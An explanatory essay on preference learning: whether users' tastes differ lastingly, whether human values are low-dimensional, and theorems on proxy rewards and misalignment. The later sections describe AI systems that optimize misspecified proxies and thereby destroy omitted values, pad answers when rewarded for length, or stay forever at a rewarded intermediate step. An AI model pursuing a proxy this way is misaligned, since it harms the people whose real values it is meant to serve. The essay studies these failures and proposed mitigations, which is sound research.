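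All of these win rates are predictions. The researchers drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes and used the same model to predict their choices. They did not estimate any real user's tastes from that user's votes, and nobody voted on the routers' selections.

### Measuring spread with one vote per person

Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues did not use those links, so their study in effect has one vote per user. It can estimate how widely tastes vary in the population, but not any individual's tastes.

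Differences between people can be detected in win rates even when each person votes only once. Suppose response A leads B by 2 points, so it wins 88% of the time. If A gains a table and nobody cares about tables, it still wins 88%. If half of the users give the table +2 and half give it −2, A leads by 4 for the first half and wins 98% of their votes, but ties for the second half and wins 50%. Its overall win rate falls to 74%. The average taste for tables is 0 in both cases, but disagreement moves the win rate towards 50%. Arena also allows votes for "both bad", which provide similar evidence.

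The same fall would occur if each user sometimes wanted a table and sometimes did not. Someone may want a table when comparing phones but not when asking for advice about a breakup. The three prompt scores can account for only part of this variation, and the model attributes the rest to differences between users. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes, but their routers depend on the differences being lasting. In simulated data, their procedure recovered the larger standard deviations to within 5%, but they simulated those data assuming that the model was correct.

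The study also doesn't test whether the differences fit a few dimensions, because the model assumes that tastes are independent of each other. If people who like emoji also tend to like tables and bold text, a single taste for decoration might account for much of the variation, but the simulated users would still have independent tastes for all three. To test for low rank, the researchers would have to estimate the correlations among tastes.

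### Can both results be right?

If the tastes estimated from Arena were lasting, they should be easy to notice in predictions. The nine style tastes with the most reliable estimates, including the five in the table, together add a variance of about 0.9 to the lead. Suppose the part of the lead that everyone agrees on has a variance of 1. The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model adds about 3.3, for a total of 5.2. The arcsine formula that relates correlation to accuracy then gives

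without the user's tastes: r = √(1/5.2) = 0.44, or 64% accuracy

with the user's tastes: r = √(1.9/5.2) = 0.60, or 71% accuracy

This rough estimate is probably too high, since two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar formatting. But even a gain of 3 points would have stood out in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, who found none.

Having few choices per user might explain the null result on PRISM, but that explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment. More likely, much of the spread on Arena comes from people wanting different things at different times. Both studies could then be right, because tastes would vary widely from vote to vote and a user's past choices would be little help in predicting the next one. Prolific's finding that rater profiles did not help predict votes in HUMAINE also supports this explanation, although a profile is a poor substitute for a record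 of someone's choices.

The responses on Arena also come from many chatbots that format their answers differently, while those in Community Alignment come from one model that wrote them to express different values. Each dataset can therefore measure only some tastes. On Arena, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. On Community Alignment, always picking the answer with more words correctly predicts the preferred one 50.8% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues also measured emoji, tables and links directly, whereas Eldagla and colleagues relied on an embedding that may represent these features poorly.

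Researchers could check some of this with existing data. They could fit personal weights for Fradkin and colleagues' style features on Community Alignment, which would show whether the embedding was the problem. They could also use the linked votes on Arena to test whether a user's taste in one vote predicts their taste in the next, though mostly within a single sitting.

A decisive experiment would need new data. Several hundred people could each make about 200 choices over several weeks from a common pool of prompts and responses. Researchers should vary both the style and content of the responses and show some comparisons twice. This design would provide the datasets Shenfeld and colleagues ask for, in which many people judge the same responses, and the repeated choices by the same users over a longer period that Fradkin and colleagues ask for.

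The researchers would fit each person's weights to the early sessions and use them to predict choices in the last one. If a person's own weights predicted no better than the shared reward, lasting differences would be too small to matter for these responses. If they predicted better within a session but not weeks later, the differences would come from passing moods or needs. If the advantage lasted, the researchers could refit with 20, 50, 100 and 200 choices per person to see whether the best K levels off or keeps rising as choices are added.

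## What low dimensionality would mean for aligning AI

Low-dimensional tastes can be learned from fewer choices, which could help with alignment as well as personalization. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value, and a system can't pursue values it hasn't learned. If values also have few dimensions, a feasible amount of data about human behaviour might be enough to learn them. The main objection is that a system can use a low-dimensional description of people's values to predict their choices almost perfectly, yet still do great harm when it acts on that description.

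### The optimistic argument

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels. In the post, r is a long list of n rewards that could matter to a person, and s is a much shorter list of k numbers obtained by projecting r. If only s drives behaviour, an observer has to learn k quantities instead of n. The post treats people's inconsistency as evidence of this compression, since compression discards information and should make some choices inconsistent.

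The argument needs four premises, and they don't all depend on the same kind of evidence.

| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A few quantities drive people's behaviour | Predictive sufficiency for each person |
| Learning fewer quantities takes fewer observations | Predictive sufficiency, and knowing which quantities they are |
| Researchers have found signs of those quantities in AI models | Predictive sufficiency, although the post mostly cites variance explained |
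| A system that acts on those quantities will produce outcomes people value | More than any of the three measures can show |

Label coverage supports none of these premises, though a list of common reasons could help researchers choose which quantities to test. Variance explained is not much better as evidence. The post cites Luo and colleagues' finding that the reward heads with the most variance tend to perform well, but high variance doesn't make a direction relevant to choices. It also quotes a study in which four components, with about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training on a language model. This is closer to the evidence the argument needs, but it concerns a model's behaviour, not people's.

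### Checking the sample size

The post takes its numbers from a theorem that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved about learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm observes an expert, such as a driver, and looks for a way of acting that earns about as much reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as the car's lane and its distance from the next car. The theorem states that m demonstrations are enough if

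m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the system's total reward may fall short of the expert's, δ is the chance of missing that target, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000, which is 177 times as many. The post concludes that we are doomed if complex values take 20 billion samples to learn.

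The arithmetic is right, but the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the post treats it as necessary. Far fewer can be enough. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moved around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The post's settings would give about a billion demonstrations there, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few. The post is right about the direction of the effect, since the algorithm learned from fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which features had nonzero weight.

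The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. With γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% would be ε = 10, and using that value would divide every figure by 10,000.

Even the ratio of 177 comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng bound the combined error over all k features, so each feature needs a more precise estimate as k grows. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, bound only the largest error in any single feature. That is enough because the weights add up to 1, so the error in total reward is at most a weighted average of the feature errors. The factor k then drops out, leaving only its logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

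| Calculation, with γ = 0.99 | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's formula, post's settings | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng's formula, 10% tolerance | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire's formula, 10% tolerance | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

The last row assumes that the algorithm's other errors are negligible.

Developers mostly learn from preference comparisons rather than demonstrations, and the number of weights matters more for comparisons. If each weight adds 0.72/n bits of loss after n comparisons, as it does for one user's weights, keeping the total below 0.01 bits takes about 72 comparisons per weight. That is 720 comparisons for 10 weights and 72,000 for 1,000. Even 4,096 weights, one for each entry of a typical embedding, would take about 295,000 comparisons, and Luo and colleagues had 550,000. *Leveraging Sparsity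 for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) shows that fewer comparisons are enough when most weights are zero. Low dimensionality therefore matters a lot for learning one person's taste from a few dozen answers, but much less for learning a reward that everyone shares.

The post proposes a test of its main claim. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. But inconsistent choices or missing features would also make predictions level off, so this result would be hard to interpret.

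Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is also too weak to support the optimistic argument. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. It only guarantees a total reward similar to the expert's in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. People want advanced AI to do things that no expert has demonstrated, such as curing diseases, and the guarantee doesn't extend to those.

### Complexity and fragility

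Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that human values take a long description (complexity) and lose most of their worth if the description leaves something out (fragility). In *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that the future would lose most of its expected value if any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness were lost. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay its best experience forever. One that placed no value on conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoys.

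Neither property depends directly on the number of dimensions, so showing that values have few dimensions would not answer Yudkowsky. If the value of the future were sympathy times boredom times consciousness, it would have three dimensions and still be fragile, because a zero in any of them would make the product zero. If it were instead the sum of 1,000 equally important parts, losing one would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

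A single dimension can also be complex. One commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites research in which one or a few directions inside a language model control whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another replies that such a direction works only because the rest of the model already represents goodness. A model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The first commenter then suggests 8 gigabytes as an upper limit on the space needed to store a decent approximation of goodness, since a model with 8 billion parameters contains one. Storage size seems a fair measure of complexity, and it has little to do with k.

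### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalized the worry about omissions as a theorem. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot receives a proxy for this utility that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest, and it maximizes that proxy.

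If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this isn't necessarily bad, since people may not mind the lowest level very much. Their main theorem guarantees a bad result under two conditions:

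- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or how the robot optimizes them. The guarantee provably fails without compactness.

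The paper's example shows why the second condition matters. The designers of a content feed care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. The loss is serious but limited, because pushing diversity below zero would not free any more resources.

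### A two-good example

Suppose people divide 10 units of resources between food, a, and clean water, b, and their utility is

utility = 0.95 ln a + 0.05 ln b

In the past, people chose between options that left some resources unspent. Food varied evenly between 2 and 9 units, but water only between 0.45 and 0.55. If people always picked the option with higher utility, one could predict about 99.7% of their choices by assuming they picked the one with more food. Food would also account for more than 99.99% of the variance in utility and be the deciding reason in nearly every choice, so by all three measures one could ignore water.

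Now a system learns from these data that people want food, and it controls all 10 units.

| Food | Water | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.10 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.06 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 9.999999 | 0.000001 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0 | −∞ |

The first row is a typical past option and the second is the best possible division. The system continues past the best division because giving up more water always allows a little more food. Utility falls without limit as water approaches zero. Predictive sufficiency on past choices doesn't extend to outcomes produced by optimization, because the system moves water far outside the range in which people made those choices. On a logarithmic scale, where water has no lowest level, this example meets both of the theorem's conditions.

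But water has to fall to about a millionth of a unit before people are worse off than with the typical past option. If it stopped falling at 0.01 units, they would lose only 0.15 compared with the best division. The loss is unlimited only if people can't do without the good and the system can remove all of it, which is plausible for water but not for emoji.

In this example, leaving a feature out is disastrous, but giving it a weight five times too small does little harm. A system that gave water a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, and food the other 0.99, would stop at 0.1 units of water and lose only 0.04.

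### Extensions of the theorem

Misjudged weights can be worse in other cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. It proves that, when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a given bad outcome exactly when that outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. A restaurant's AI system might give weight to both meals served and customer satisfaction and still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the two-good example, swapping the two weights would leave people with 0.5 units of food and a utility of −0.55.

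Another of their theorems applies to tests of accuracy. Suppose developers approve a system only if its values are very close to people's in nearly all states of the world. However strict the test, some disastrous set of values will pass it. One can construct such a set by copying people's values almost everywhere and adding a narrow spike in value at the worst possible state. A powerful enough optimizer will find that spike, so high held-out accuracy can't rule out disaster.

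These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as unnatural. We can't say how worried we should be without a theory of which values training tends to produce.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on the information a designer would have to supply to make a reward safe for a very capable system. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before reaching one that the system could bring about. For an AI system that maintains an energy grid's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

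The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so judging one outcome gives no information about any other. This contradicts low dimensionality, because if reward depended on ten known features, a few judgments would give a lot of information about every outcome. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes in the same cluster have identical rewards, but the clusters are still independent. The optimistic and pessimistic calculations differ mainly because they make opposite assumptions about how far judgments generalize.

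The bound is also not always large. Suppose a reward of 0.5 counts as safe, optimizing an unrelated reward gives about 0.01, and the system could bring about any particular outcome with probability one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. It becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are far rarer or much harder to bring about.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much, such as steps that matter only as means to a goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the system gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward also gives a small amount for an intermediate step, the system gets more reward on average by staying at that step forever. Features that predict people's choices are often means to something else they want. For example,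 people may pick longer answers because they tend to be more informative, but a system rewarded for length itself would pad its answers.

### Limiting optimization, continued feedback and better data

One reply is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a reward that contains very little information can improve on the starting point if the optimization is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimization, but developers already limit it, for example by keeping a chatbot close to the model it started from.

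Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one. In the two-good example, a quantilizer that picks from the 10% of possible divisions of the 10 units with the most food gets an average utility of 2.09, almost as high as the maximum of 2.10. Picking from the top 1% gives 2.02, and always taking the top option gives −∞. This works even if nobody knows that water matters, but it also prevents a system from finding a rare action that is much better than the rest.

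Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider telling the robot to leave omitted attributes as they are. With water held at 0.5 units, maximizing food gives the best division. But a designer who has forgotten about water can't tell the robot to hold it fixed, and a robot told to leave everything else unchanged could do very little.

They also show that regular feedback can help. At each step, the person puts into the proxy whichever attributes would currently add the most utility per unit of resources. With 9.9 units of food and 0.1 of water, another unit of water is worth about five times as much as another unit of food, so the person would switch the proxy to water. In the model, this guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them. The person also has to notice that the water is running out, which may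 be the hardest requirement when a system acts quickly or its effects are difficult to see.

Better data would address the problem earlier. If people chose with the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, establishing that water has any weight would take roughly a million comparisons like the past ones. If water instead varied from 0.05 to 5 units, about 2,000 would be enough. Comparisons can't measure a preference for a feature that stays constant, so researchers can learn far more by varying neglected features than by collecting more of the same comparisons.

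Developers can also ask people about features directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) collects people's preferences about individual features as well as their choices between whole options. In tests with six features, adding the feature preferences helped most when only a few of the features affected the reward. Someone still has to think of the right features to ask about.

### What each measure is good for

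A company could use label coverage to audit its reward model by collecting the reasons users give and checking that the model responds to each of them. Rare reasons deserve the most attention, since a feature that hardly varies will seldom decide a choice. The 209 categories that Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped for being too rare might be more useful for this than the 21 they kept. But people rarely mention what they take for granted, so a missing reason doesn't show that nobody cares about it.

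Variance explained is useful for describing and compressing data. A few components can replace thousands of numbers when researchers want to store embeddings or see how responses differ. Knowing which features vary least is also useful, because the data can't establish their weights. Researchers could vary those features more in the next round of data collection.

Predictive sufficiency is the right standard for personalization, at least when a system chooses among ordinary answers to an ordinary question, because the options resemble those the user has already judged and a wrong guess does little harm. Training a chatbot to maximize predicted preference is riskier, because training can produce answers unlike any that people have compared. Developers who do that should collect comparisons of the chatbot's new answers as training proceeds, and check whether the few features still predict which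 ones people prefer.
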